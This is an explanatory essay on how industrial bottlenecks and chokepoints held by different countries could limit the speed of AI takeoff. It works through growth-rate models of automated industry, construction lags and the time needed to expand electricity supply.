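# How physical and industrial bottlenecks held by different countries shape the speed of AI takeoff

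## From capable AI to physical change

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses "AI takeoff" to mean the period in which advanced AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Much of the writing on takeoff speed is about software, specifically how soon AI will outdo human experts and how far it will go after that. But even an AI that can out-think an engineer can change the physical world only as fast as people or machines can build factories, robots and power plants, make chips, and refine materials, and no country does all of these.

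In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on economic output instead, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is relative here, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. Christiano, the main defender of the gradual view, still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

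For growth this fast, doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, is easier to use than a percentage. At a continuous growth rate g, it equals 0.69 divided by g. An economy growing at 2 percent a year, roughly the current pace in rich countries, doubles in about 35 years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise people to ask how much richer they expect to be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. An economy that doubled every year for 15 years would end up more than 30,000 times its starting size, which is a good reason to ask what would limit growth.

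### Copying software and building machines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. A company that has trained such a system can immediately run as many copies as its chips allow. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the chips already in data centres could match the output of millions of competent engineers working on AI research, if the models were good enough. Probably fewer than 10,000 people do frontier AI research today.

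Robots and power plants can't be copied like software. Each robot needs its own motors, battery, sensors and metal, and a place on an assembly line. Each power plant needs its own equipment, concrete and grid connection. Software needs hardware too, but it starts with a large stock that people have already built. Once every chip is busy, another copy can't run until another chip is available.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability, driven by AI doing AI research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. Whether this loop keeps going depends largely on whether doubling the research effort on algorithms at least doubles their quality. If it doesn't, progress tapers off. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that the returns are high enough to sustain the loop. Others doubt it, and *Does it really matter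 if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) collects the arguments. The writer Ramez Naam expects diminishing returns, with each further step requiring far more chips and money. On the other side, the evaluation group METR guesses that AI already accounts for most of a recent speed-up in progress at the AI company Anthropic.

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output, driven by automated factories and robots that build more of themselves. It relies on ordinary economics, in which doubling workers, tools and buildings roughly doubles output. At present a country can double its factories but not its workforce, so doubling the factories would achieve little. If robots do the work, factories can produce the workforce too, and the country can keep using its output to build more capacity.

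Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out this idea in Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They stress that a single robot probably won't be able to copy itself, so a whole array of factories has to multiply, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Bottlenecks matter because every stage of production has to grow, including the stages in other countries.

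Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion, because cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work. AI research in particular covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work does. Office work leaves documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings that AI can learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to gather. Cognitive work also happens entirely on computers, so it avoids real-world frictions.

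Davidson and Hadshar also expect industrial growth to be slower, partly because robots improve more slowly than AI. AI chips double in computing power per dollar about every two years, and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. For robots, they guess one to four years. These ranges overlap, so this argument is not very strong. The better argument is that physical production takes longer. A trained model can run in millions of copies immediately, but producing millions of humanoid robots would take years even after someone had perfected the design. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

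Physical output could rise even before the robots arrive. Davidson and Hadshar describe an opening stage in which AI directs human workers, using phones or other sensors to watch the job and give advice, and they think this could raise physical output about tenfold. The figure deserves little weight because it comes from multiplying three rough guesses, about better workers, better-run firms and office staff who switch to manual jobs. 80,000 Hours notes that the world's car factories make about 90 million cars a year and suggests that, after conversion, they might make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots. That assumes they could get the parts. In time the industrial explosion would also speed up the intelligence explosion, because more factories mean more chips and more electricity.

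### Delay, rate and ceiling

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits output no matter how plentiful the other inputs are. It can postpone the start of fast growth (a delay), slow that growth once it starts (a lower rate), or stop output from rising past some level (a ceiling). People who argue about bottlenecks often have different effects in mind, and calculations based on each effect give very different results.

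In a hypothetical economy that would otherwise double every year, a bottleneck could delay the start of growth by three years, lengthen the doubling time from 12 months to 20, or stop growth once output reaches 20 times its starting level.

| Starting output = 1 | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 32 | 1,024 |
| Delay of three years | 4 | 128 |
| Lower rate, doubling every 20 months | 8 | 64 |
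| Ceiling at 20 | 20 | 20 |

After five years, the delay has held back the takeoff the most and the ceiling the least, but after ten years the order is reversed. A bottleneck that hardly matters early in a takeoff can therefore matter most to where it ends up, and vice versa.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates all of these effects in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), using official US records of what each industry buys from the others. On these estimates, even with AGI, electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time, then only two years to double again. Overall production would also take several years to double for the first time. If world production took four years or more to do so, Binder's explosion would count as a slow takeoff on Christiano's definition.

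Growth could be slower if the economy replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. At today's costs, it would then take closer to two years than one to double. Consumption would also slow growth, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

Binder's ceiling comes from labour. If humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

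Economists tend to take ceilings more seriously. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks in an economy "weak links". In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one can replace another, is less than one. Even if most tasks had unlimited output, the remaining tasks would therefore limit total output. In one version of the model, people keep doing a small set of tasks forever, and long-run growth falls to the slow rate at which people become more productive.

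A ceiling may only delay growth, though. A country that loses access to an imported part may be unable to raise output beyond what its stocks and remaining suppliers allow. If it then learns to make the part itself, growth resumes.

### Who holds what

A chokepoint is a bottleneck in something that only one or a few countries supply, and can therefore withhold. For example, an embargo on chipmaking tools can cut off one country without affecting its rivals. A shortage of electricians is also a bottleneck, but it isn't a chokepoint because no foreign government controls it.

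Different countries hold the capacities that matter for an industrial explosion. American companies train the frontier models, the most capable at any given time. The advanced chips that run those models depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States that make either the chips or the tools for making them. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in motors and robots. China also builds most of the world's humanoid robots.

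The country with the best AI may therefore lack the means to use it in the physical world. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether a country could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. Small differences in timing would matter a lot. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A chokepoint that delayed one country by two years but not another would give the second country the same advantage.

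### How fast, and from when

Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, using 2017 American production methods and no new science. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. Jones and Tonetti are even more cautious. In their main simulation, output in 2040 is only 4 percent higher than it would have been without any acceleration. They describe their numbers as very preliminary and used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly automation has spread, so the mechanism in their model deserves more trust than the 4 percent figure.

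The two sides are partly answering different questions. Moll and Imas measure GDP, while Binder measures physical output and declines to convert it into GDP, arguing that prices would fall so far that the conversion would mean little. Binder's yearly doublings also begin only after AGI arrives, at an unspecified date, while Moll and Imas consider a fixed period. They accept that standard growth theory doesn't rule out explosive growth, but doubt that all the conditions for it will hold at once, including fast automation across the whole economy, enough buyers for the output, and no scarce physical inputs.

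A country could automate all its labour and still have to wait for building permits, or for magnets that another country has stopped selling. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Binder, 2026) is therefore only partly right to argue that a forecast of slow growth is really a forecast that full automation won't happen, and so "a claim about technology rather than economics". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that self-copying machines might one day multiply as fast as fruit flies, but that, unlike fruit flies, they would need planning approval.

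Experience with robots gives the slower side some support. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with METR's Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls seeing sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company behind them was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere, and Lee could not name a missing breakthrough that explained why. He thinks that going from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. However, lunch delivery has thin margins, and a robot that could do any manual job would attract much more money.

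Forecasts for advanced AI differ in both date and milestone. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median forecast for full automation. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, expects superintelligence in 2027. Two weeks earlier, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, had written in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

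These forecasts are not all about the same event. AI could surpass every expert at desk work years before robots can run mines, and Patel's summary does not define "full automation". Cotra and Lee use a stricter test, which is whether AI could keep its own population growing, with its own factories, mines and power plants, if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not meet this test within 10 years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

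Anyone who shares Erdil's median could accept Moll and Imas's forecast for the next decade or so and Binder's for the years after it. The date also affects how tight the bottlenecks will be. Cotra puts current production of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands of units. If production keeps growing while the software catches up, AI that can control a robot as well as a person controls a body may have many robots available from the start.

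## How fast automated industry could copy itself

Once robots can do every job in a factory, the speed of an industrial explosion depends on how quickly equipment can produce more equipment. Dividing the value of the equipment by the value of its yearly output gives a rough estimate of how many years it needs to produce its own value in new equipment. A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year takes one year, and a factory of the same value that makes half as much takes two.

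### Two rough estimates

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar apply this calculation to all US manufacturing, using figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a US government statistics agency. By those figures, manufacturers in 2022 used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives about two years. The note gives both amounts in billions, which can't be right. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which also draws on BEA data, puts all private plant and equipment in the country at about $27 trillion. $5.4 billion would be only one five-thousandth of that, and manufacturers surely own more. The error doesn't affect the result, because only the ratio matters.

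This calculation leaves out two things that roughly cancel. New machines can start work before the two years are up, so growth compounds and the doubling time would fall to 17 months. But old machines wear out, and if a tenth of them need replacing each year, the doubling time goes back up to 22 months.

Davidson and Hadshar also note that complex factories often take more than a year to build, and that the calculation ignores the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making equipment. They think that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They also expect AI managers and engineers to get more out of the same machines, which might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. This last factor is a guess, and it accounts for most of the reduction. Without it, the doubling time stays near two years.

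Davidson and Hadshar's second estimate starts with a single humanoid robot that can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot could work three times the hours, and they assume that under AI control it would also get twice as much done per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Robots couldn't double every five months, because a robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. The factory's owner might expect to recover that cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to recover their cost in one year, and the factory cost in each robot would be ten times higher. With a doubling time of two years, it would be five times higher, but each robot would also earn $480,000 in that time. Even if factory costs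 made up the robot's whole $100,000 price, they would rise to $500,000, which its earnings would nearly cover. Building factories faster would also cost more. Builders now take one or two years to build a factory, and doubling in five months would leave them only weeks.

These corrections raise the estimate to one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then bring it back down to about a year, because AI could take over the design, planning and office work that might account for half of a robot's cost. They trust this method less than the one based on US manufacturing.

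In the note's main text, the number of robots doubles in "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was strong, so a doubling time of a year or two wouldn't be far from what has happened before. However, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Binder does almost the same calculation but gets a much shorter payback time of six weeks. He values a robot's work at $30 an hour for every hour of the year, or about $260,000 a year, which is close to Davidson and Hadshar's figure. But he assumes a price of $30,000, because a humanoid robot uses similar parts to a car and should cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make it in similar numbers. On either estimate, the number of robots could take longer to double than a robot takes to pay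 for itself, because making more robots also requires factory capacity and enough motors, steel and electricity.

### Counting every industry

Binder includes all of those suppliers by using input-output tables, the official records of purchases between industries. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, now called the Von Neumann growth rate.

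*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses three matrices, which are square grids with one number for every pair of industries. Matrix A holds the ingredients of each industry's output, such as the machinery that goes into a dollar's worth of cars as components. Matrix B holds the installed capital (buildings, machines and vehicles), such as the machinery that a car plant must have to make a dollar's worth of cars a year. Matrix D holds the depreciation, such as the amount of that installed machinery that wears out each year.

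A made-up economy with only two industries, steel and machines, shows how the calculation works. Steel is an ingredient, machines are the only capital, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year.

| For each $1 of yearly output | Steel industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used as an ingredient (A) | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machines installed (B) | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Machines worn out each year (D) | $0.20 | $0.10 |

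Suppose the machine industry uses $40 of steel to make $100 of machines a year. The steel industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it has to make $50 of steel to sell $40. Each industry needs $100 of installed machines to produce this, for a total of $200. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 add to the stock. The economy therefore grows at 80/200, or 0.40 a year, and doubles in 0.69/0.40, or 1.7 years. Steel would pile up if the economy made more of it than this, and some of the machine industry would stand idle if it made less.

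Running the machines for longer speeds up growth considerably. If both industries doubled their machines' hours, they would need only $100 of machines for the same output. With wear still at a tenth of the stock, $10 of new machines would go to replacements and $90 to expansion, and the growth rate would rise to 0.90. This assumes that machines wear out with age rather than use. Binder makes the same assumption, and finds that letting wear rise with output would lower his fastest growth rate by at most about nine percentage points.

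With hundreds of industries the same bookkeeping becomes one equation. If x is the list of every industry's output and g is the growth rate, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Output equals ingredients, plus replacements, plus new capital. This rearranges to

(I − A − D)⁻¹ B x = (1/g) x

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. Multiplying a list by a matrix usually changes the proportions between its entries. A list whose proportions stay the same is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor by which it grows or shrinks is an eigenvalue. Here the eigenvector is the mix of industries that can expand together without shortages or leftovers, and the eigenvalue is 1/g. A result called the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that the largest eigenvalue comes with a mix in which every industry's output is positive. In the steel and machine economy, the eigenvalue is 2.5,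 which gives a growth rate of 0.40, and the mix is one dollar of steel to two of machines.

Binder fills the matrices with US data for 2017, covering 398 industries. The capital data cover only about 70 broad groups, so every industry in a group gets the same ratio of capital to output. He also adds the roads, water systems and public power utilities that private industry relies on, which raises the total capital stock from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

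### Putting a price on robots and computing

At this stage the model treats labour as free. Binder then adds two more industries, one that builds robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Every industry has to buy computing in proportion to the labour it used to employ, plus robots for the physical part of that labour. The robot industry uses a blend of the inputs for machinery, electronics, motor vehicles and electrical equipment, and its factories resemble car factories. A $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers because it can work around the clock.

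The computing needs are much less certain. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and its plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At the central figure, one eight-chip server would replace about 130 workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. If each worker cost $70,000 a year, the server would pay for itself in under three weeks.

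In Binder's detailed results, with factories running day and night, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and stretches the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. This doesn't really support the claim in his article for general readers that even such a rise would not slow growth significantly. The range of the computing estimate is also easily wide enough to allow a tenfold error. Still, an economy that doubles every 18 months would be growing far faster than any has before.

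The table below gives annual growth rates from *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row includes the adjustments in the rows above it. "Emergency running" means wartime-style production at all hours with realistic stops for maintenance, and "no downtime" means every plant runs all 168 hours of the week.

| | Current hours | Emergency running | No downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
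| Robots and computing at cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. Before consumption, that means growth of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, or a doubling time between 1.2 years and 9 months. His figure of roughly a year comes from this range.

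The table's correction for mining and fuel is probably too small. Binder doubles the capital needed to extract minerals, oil and gas, and treats this as covering both poorer ores and a switch to renewable power. Poorer ores matter little in the model, but a full switch away from fossil fuels matters much more. Using projected 2030 costs, he calculates that the rate under emergency running would fall to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries or 0.50 with nuclear power, even before construction lags, compared with 0.70 in the table. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

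To account for consumption, Binder uses the Ramsey rule, a standard economic formula in which a planner chooses how much to consume now and how much to invest for later. The best growth rate is (g − ρ)/θ, where g is the maximum growth rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and θ is how quickly additional consumption loses its value to them. Setting ρ to 10 percent a year and θ to 1.5 reproduces the bottom row of the table, with doubling times of 2.2 years under emergency running and 1.2 years with no downtime. Estimates of θ range from about 1 to 2, so consumption could slow growth only a little or cut it by more than half. Binder suspects that rivalry between firms and between states would increase reinvestment, since anyone who consumed half their output would soon fall behind a rival who consumed nothing.

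### What the maximum means

The Von Neumann rate is the maximum growth rate of an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In that mix, construction makes up nearly 20 percent of output, compared with under 5 percent of the US economy today, and the share of machinery rises sixteenfold to 17 percent. Robots account for only 1.4 percent and data centres for 0.5 percent. Shifting from today's mix would take several years, with electricity among the slowest parts to expand.

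Growth theory supports the basic mechanism. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would sharply raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research. Automating research alone might not have this effect. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, reasonably objected that Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The model contains no buyers, investors or governments, so it can't show whether anyone would want to build at the maximum rate.

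Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to check whether the United States is unusual. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies inflate output by booking profits there, and the United Kingdom, where the data look faulty. The others range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, and the average is 0.54, a doubling time of 1.3 years.

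These results are probably a little low because the international tables have only 45 industries, and averaging productive industries together with less productive ones leaves out some of the fastest routes to growth. The US rate is 0.54 in these tables, compared with 0.61 in the detailed ones. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which groups US industry into 71 sectors, reports a similar gap, with 0.71 instead of 0.79 under emergency running.

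### Why waiting costs more when growth is fast

A construction lag is the time between committing materials to a plant and getting output from it. A one-year lag hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, but in one that doubles every year, materials that sit in an unfinished building for a year could have helped to produce an equal amount of new materials.

A model with a single industry shows the size of the effect. Let a be the new capital that each unit of existing capital produces in a year, and let τ be the lag in years. The capital that starts work today came out of the economy as it was τ years ago. If the economy grows at rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of exp(−gτ). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

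g = a·exp(−gτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides, because faster growth makes the lag more expensive, and the expense slows growth. Solving the equation for two values of a gives these growth rates:

| | No lag | Lag of six months | Lag of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| a = 8 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Equipment that is ten times as productive makes the economy grow ten times as fast if there is no construction lag, but less than three times as fast if the lag is two years. When the lag is long compared with the economy's doubling time, growth rises only with the logarithm of equipment productivity, so faster construction raises growth far more than better machines do.

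In the full model, Binder assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders use materials gradually, so the average lag is about half the construction time, and a six-month lag means a building takes about a year to finish. Most factories currently take one to two years. If the average lag for buildings were two years, the growth rate under emergency running would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, even if equipment arrived instantly.

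Binder later gave each industry its own lag, and the overall result barely changed. But he assumed that AGI would eliminate all permit delays and that builders would match the fastest construction times ever achieved. He also left out order backlogs, so a large power transformer counts as three months of fabrication, although buyers may wait years for one. Leaving out backlogs makes sense if transformer factories expand as fast as everything else, but a buyer whose foreign supplier has no plans to expand would still have to wait.

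### Different ways to make the same things

These results all assume that factories keep using the methods of 2017, with robots in place of people. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In a robot economy, labour would be cheap, but machines would be valuable because each could be making more machines. Binder therefore asked how much faster industry could grow if producers changed their methods without inventing anything new. His central estimate is a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

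The change Binder trusts most is removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This raises the rate under emergency running from 0.68 to 0.88, after construction lags. A second change is to run the average plant more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output than the average plant from the same inputs, though Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of this gap.

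Producers could also build flimsier equipment. A machine designed to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy will be a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out. Producers could make more machines sooner if they built cheaper ones that last a few years. There is little evidence for how far this could go. The AI model Claude estimated the limit for each type of equipment without using measurements.

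Finally, producers could use more labour and less machinery, as they did in the past. The maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies kept replacing workers with equipment. A 1947 steel mill needs far more workers than a modern one but uses less capital per ton of steel, which would be a good trade if robots were cheap. Binder combined US tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and used a computer to choose the best method for each of 97 comparable products.

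Old methods raise the rate to 1.12 if Binder counts only the products that are easiest to compare, such as those measurable in tons or kilowatt-hours, and removes the costs of human presence. With all 97 products and the other changes included, the rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84. His range depends on how many of these changes would work together in practice. The lower end needs only fairly modest ones. The upper end needs old methods, flimsy machines, well-run plants and very fast construction all at once. It also assumes that the economy reinvests everything. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take about twice as long. Binder hasn't recalculated how switching methods would affect demand for scarce resources.

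### Learning and the outer limits

Growth could speed up further as producers gain experience, because costs tend to fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles (a learning curve). In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collect, costs across the whole economy halve after about three doublings, but computer chip costs halve after only a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot costs to halve after one to five doublings, and once a robot costs half as much, the same factories can make twice as many.

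If the number of robots doubles once a year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. Continuing the series forever would take six years. Real growth would hit a physical limit before then, so it matters where that limit lies. The curves are also uncertain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought note argued that learning should depend on how intelligent the workers are, and all the historical data come from humans.

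Living things give a rough idea of how fast complicated machines could ever copy themselves. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies, which have brains and can respond to their surroundings, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time. The comparison is imperfect because fruit flies live on ready-made food, while an industrial economy has to make its own materials, such as steel.

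Davidson and Hadshar also estimated how many robots Earth could support. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built by 2025. On typical learning curves, the doubling time would fall to hours or days before robots became that numerous. This calculation covers only robots, and a single type of plant or machine with a slower learning curve could slow the growth of all the rest.

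Energy gives a more concrete limit. If a solar panel takes as much energy to make as it produces in ten days, an economy that runs on those panels can't grow by more than about 10 percent a day, however good its factories are. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs the lightest solar power system that could plausibly work. It has plastic film panels that last a year, iron-based batteries and long power lines. The system could double in a little over two weeks, including the factories that make the parts and the time they take to build. Some of its components, especially the solar cells, haven't yet reached commercial scale.

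Binder doesn't conclude from this that the whole economy could double in weeks. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film and aluminium wire, and he thinks they might limit growth more. They are also harder to analyse from basic physics. The most extreme growth rates are therefore based on the industries that are easiest to analyse, although many of the chokepoints between countries are in the supply chains for robots, vehicles and chips.

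### An economy with no imports

Binder's most important assumption for the politics of takeoff is that the economy is closed. His model has no exports, and the economy makes all of its own inputs. US car plants buy many foreign parts, for example, but the model treats those parts as if American factories made them with American methods. This is reasonable for the world as a whole, which has no outside trading partners. It would also be reasonable for a country that had every industry at home, but no country does.

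The calculation measures how much output each country gets from its existing capital, assuming it could make every type of capital it uses. It doesn't measure whether the country knows how to make that capital, so the results are misleading if read as forecasts. Greece, for example, comes out at 0.51 a year, ahead of Japan at 0.50 and Germany at 0.39, but it would be unlikely to build its own machine tools and chip plants faster than Germany if cut off from the rest of the world.

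A country that imports an essential input can grow at the Von Neumann rate only as long as its supplies of that input grow equally fast. An economy that doubles every year needs its foreign suppliers to double their deliveries every year too, unless it starts making the input itself. In the two-industry example, an economy that bought all its steel abroad would grow faster than 0.40 at first, because it could use every machine to make more machines. If the supplier then stopped selling steel, the economy couldn't make any more machines once its stocks ran out. Binder's model also assumes that each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Producers could often find substitutes, but some inputs would be very hard to replace.

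Even a table of 398 industries is too coarse to list every such input separately. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and come only from the Dutch company ASML. The table includes these machines in a broader category, and the calculation assumes that more factories could produce everything in that category. When readers raised the problem of chip production, Binder said he doubted that it would hold back growth, but admitted that he hadn't studied it in detail and that there might be a bottleneck hidden within a larger sector.

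The comparison leaves out China, the country with the strongest claim to having most industries at home, because Binder said he could not find reliable data. He guessed that China's maximum growth rate would be somewhat higher than that of the OECD countries, because its industry uses more labour relative to machinery, much as American industry did in earlier decades. His guess is based only on production methods. If imports stopped, the range of things a country can already make would matter more than a small difference in its maximum growth rate.

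## The change-over from today's industry, and why electricity is slowest

An economy that doubles every year has to spend most of its output on machines, metals and buildings that produce more of the same. Rich countries are far from this. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of what they reinvest only replaces worn-out equipment. Private investment in physical things, including housing, is about 13 percent of US output.

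Most of the roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment in the United States is also the wrong kind for industry, because it is in sectors such as housing, offices, shops and healthcare. Binder tested whether a planner could speed up the change-over by tearing some of this down and reusing the parts. Even on unrealistically generous assumptions about how much the planner could recover, this saved a few months at most, because people still need most of these buildings and a house contains little that a factory can use.

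### A small automated sector

Binder begins with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Investors divert a fixed share of the ordinary economy's output into a new sector where robots do all the work, and this sector reinvests everything it makes. Let Y be the yearly output of the ordinary economy, s the share that investors divert, K the automated sector's capital and g its maximum growth rate. The sector's capital grows from its own production and from the outside investment:

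dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts from nothing and the ordinary economy stays the same size, then after t years

K = (sY/g)(exp(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector also produces Y a year. If each dollar of yearly output takes v dollars of capital, the sector needs capital of vY by then. Setting K equal to vY gives the time to the first doubling:

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/s)

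T does not depend on Y, so a large economy takes as long as a small one. The share invested appears only inside a logarithm, so it matters less than one might expect. The table below gives T in years, with v set to 3 as a round figure.

| Share of output invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

With g at 0.6, cutting investment from 1 percent of output to 0.1 percent adds less than four years. The automated sector soon grows mainly from its own production, so starting with a tenth of the investment delays it only by the time it needs to grow tenfold. Binder's own figures for the US economy are similar, at about five years if investors put in 13 percent of output and about twelve years if they put in 0.1 percent.

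This is good evidence that an industrial explosion could start without a national effort, but it is less reassuring for a country with rivals. In the equation for K, the automated sector's capital is proportional to s, so a country that invests a tenth as much as its rival will always have a tenth as much automated industry, unless it raises its investment or grows faster.

### All the industries together

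An economy that mostly makes consumer goods has few machine tools to sell, but the simple model assumes that the ordinary economy can supply whatever the automated sector needs. Binder therefore built a second model, which divides US industry into 71 sectors and tracks the equipment in each.

An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to add more. No sector can produce more than its installed equipment allows. As in the maximum-growth calculation, new equipment must come from the output left after industries meet their own needs, but here the planner must also keep consumers' living standards where they are today.

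The planner's goal makes very little difference to what should be built first. According to the turnpike theorem, a result from the economics of growth, the best long-term plan for almost any product is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the product near the end. A planner who only wanted shoes would still begin with machinery, just as a driver on a long journey will join the motorway even if it doesn't lead straight to the destination.

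In this model, output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months, because the United States now makes little of them relative to what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, the sector that includes electricity, are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth. Binder uses utilities as a proxy for energy production, although the official category also covers piped gas and water. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach each multiple of their present output if new equipment can start work immediately.

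| | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at cost, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at cost, emergency running | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Electricity is slow to expand partly because it is already a big industry. A planner can double the output of machine tools by redirecting a small amount of steel and factory space, but doubling electricity output takes a much larger share of the economy's resources. Power stations also need a lot of equipment for each dollar of electricity they sell. After the first doubling, the economy has largely shifted to its new mix of industries, and later doublings take little longer than they would at the maximum growth rate.

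Binder thinks an average construction lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic, and this lengthens the first doubling under emergency running from 2.4 years to about four. Higher consumption lengthens it further, as the next table shows (in years, also under emergency running).

| Share of output reinvested | Average construction lag | Power doubles | Power quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
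| 50% | Six months | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | Six months | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | More than 10 |

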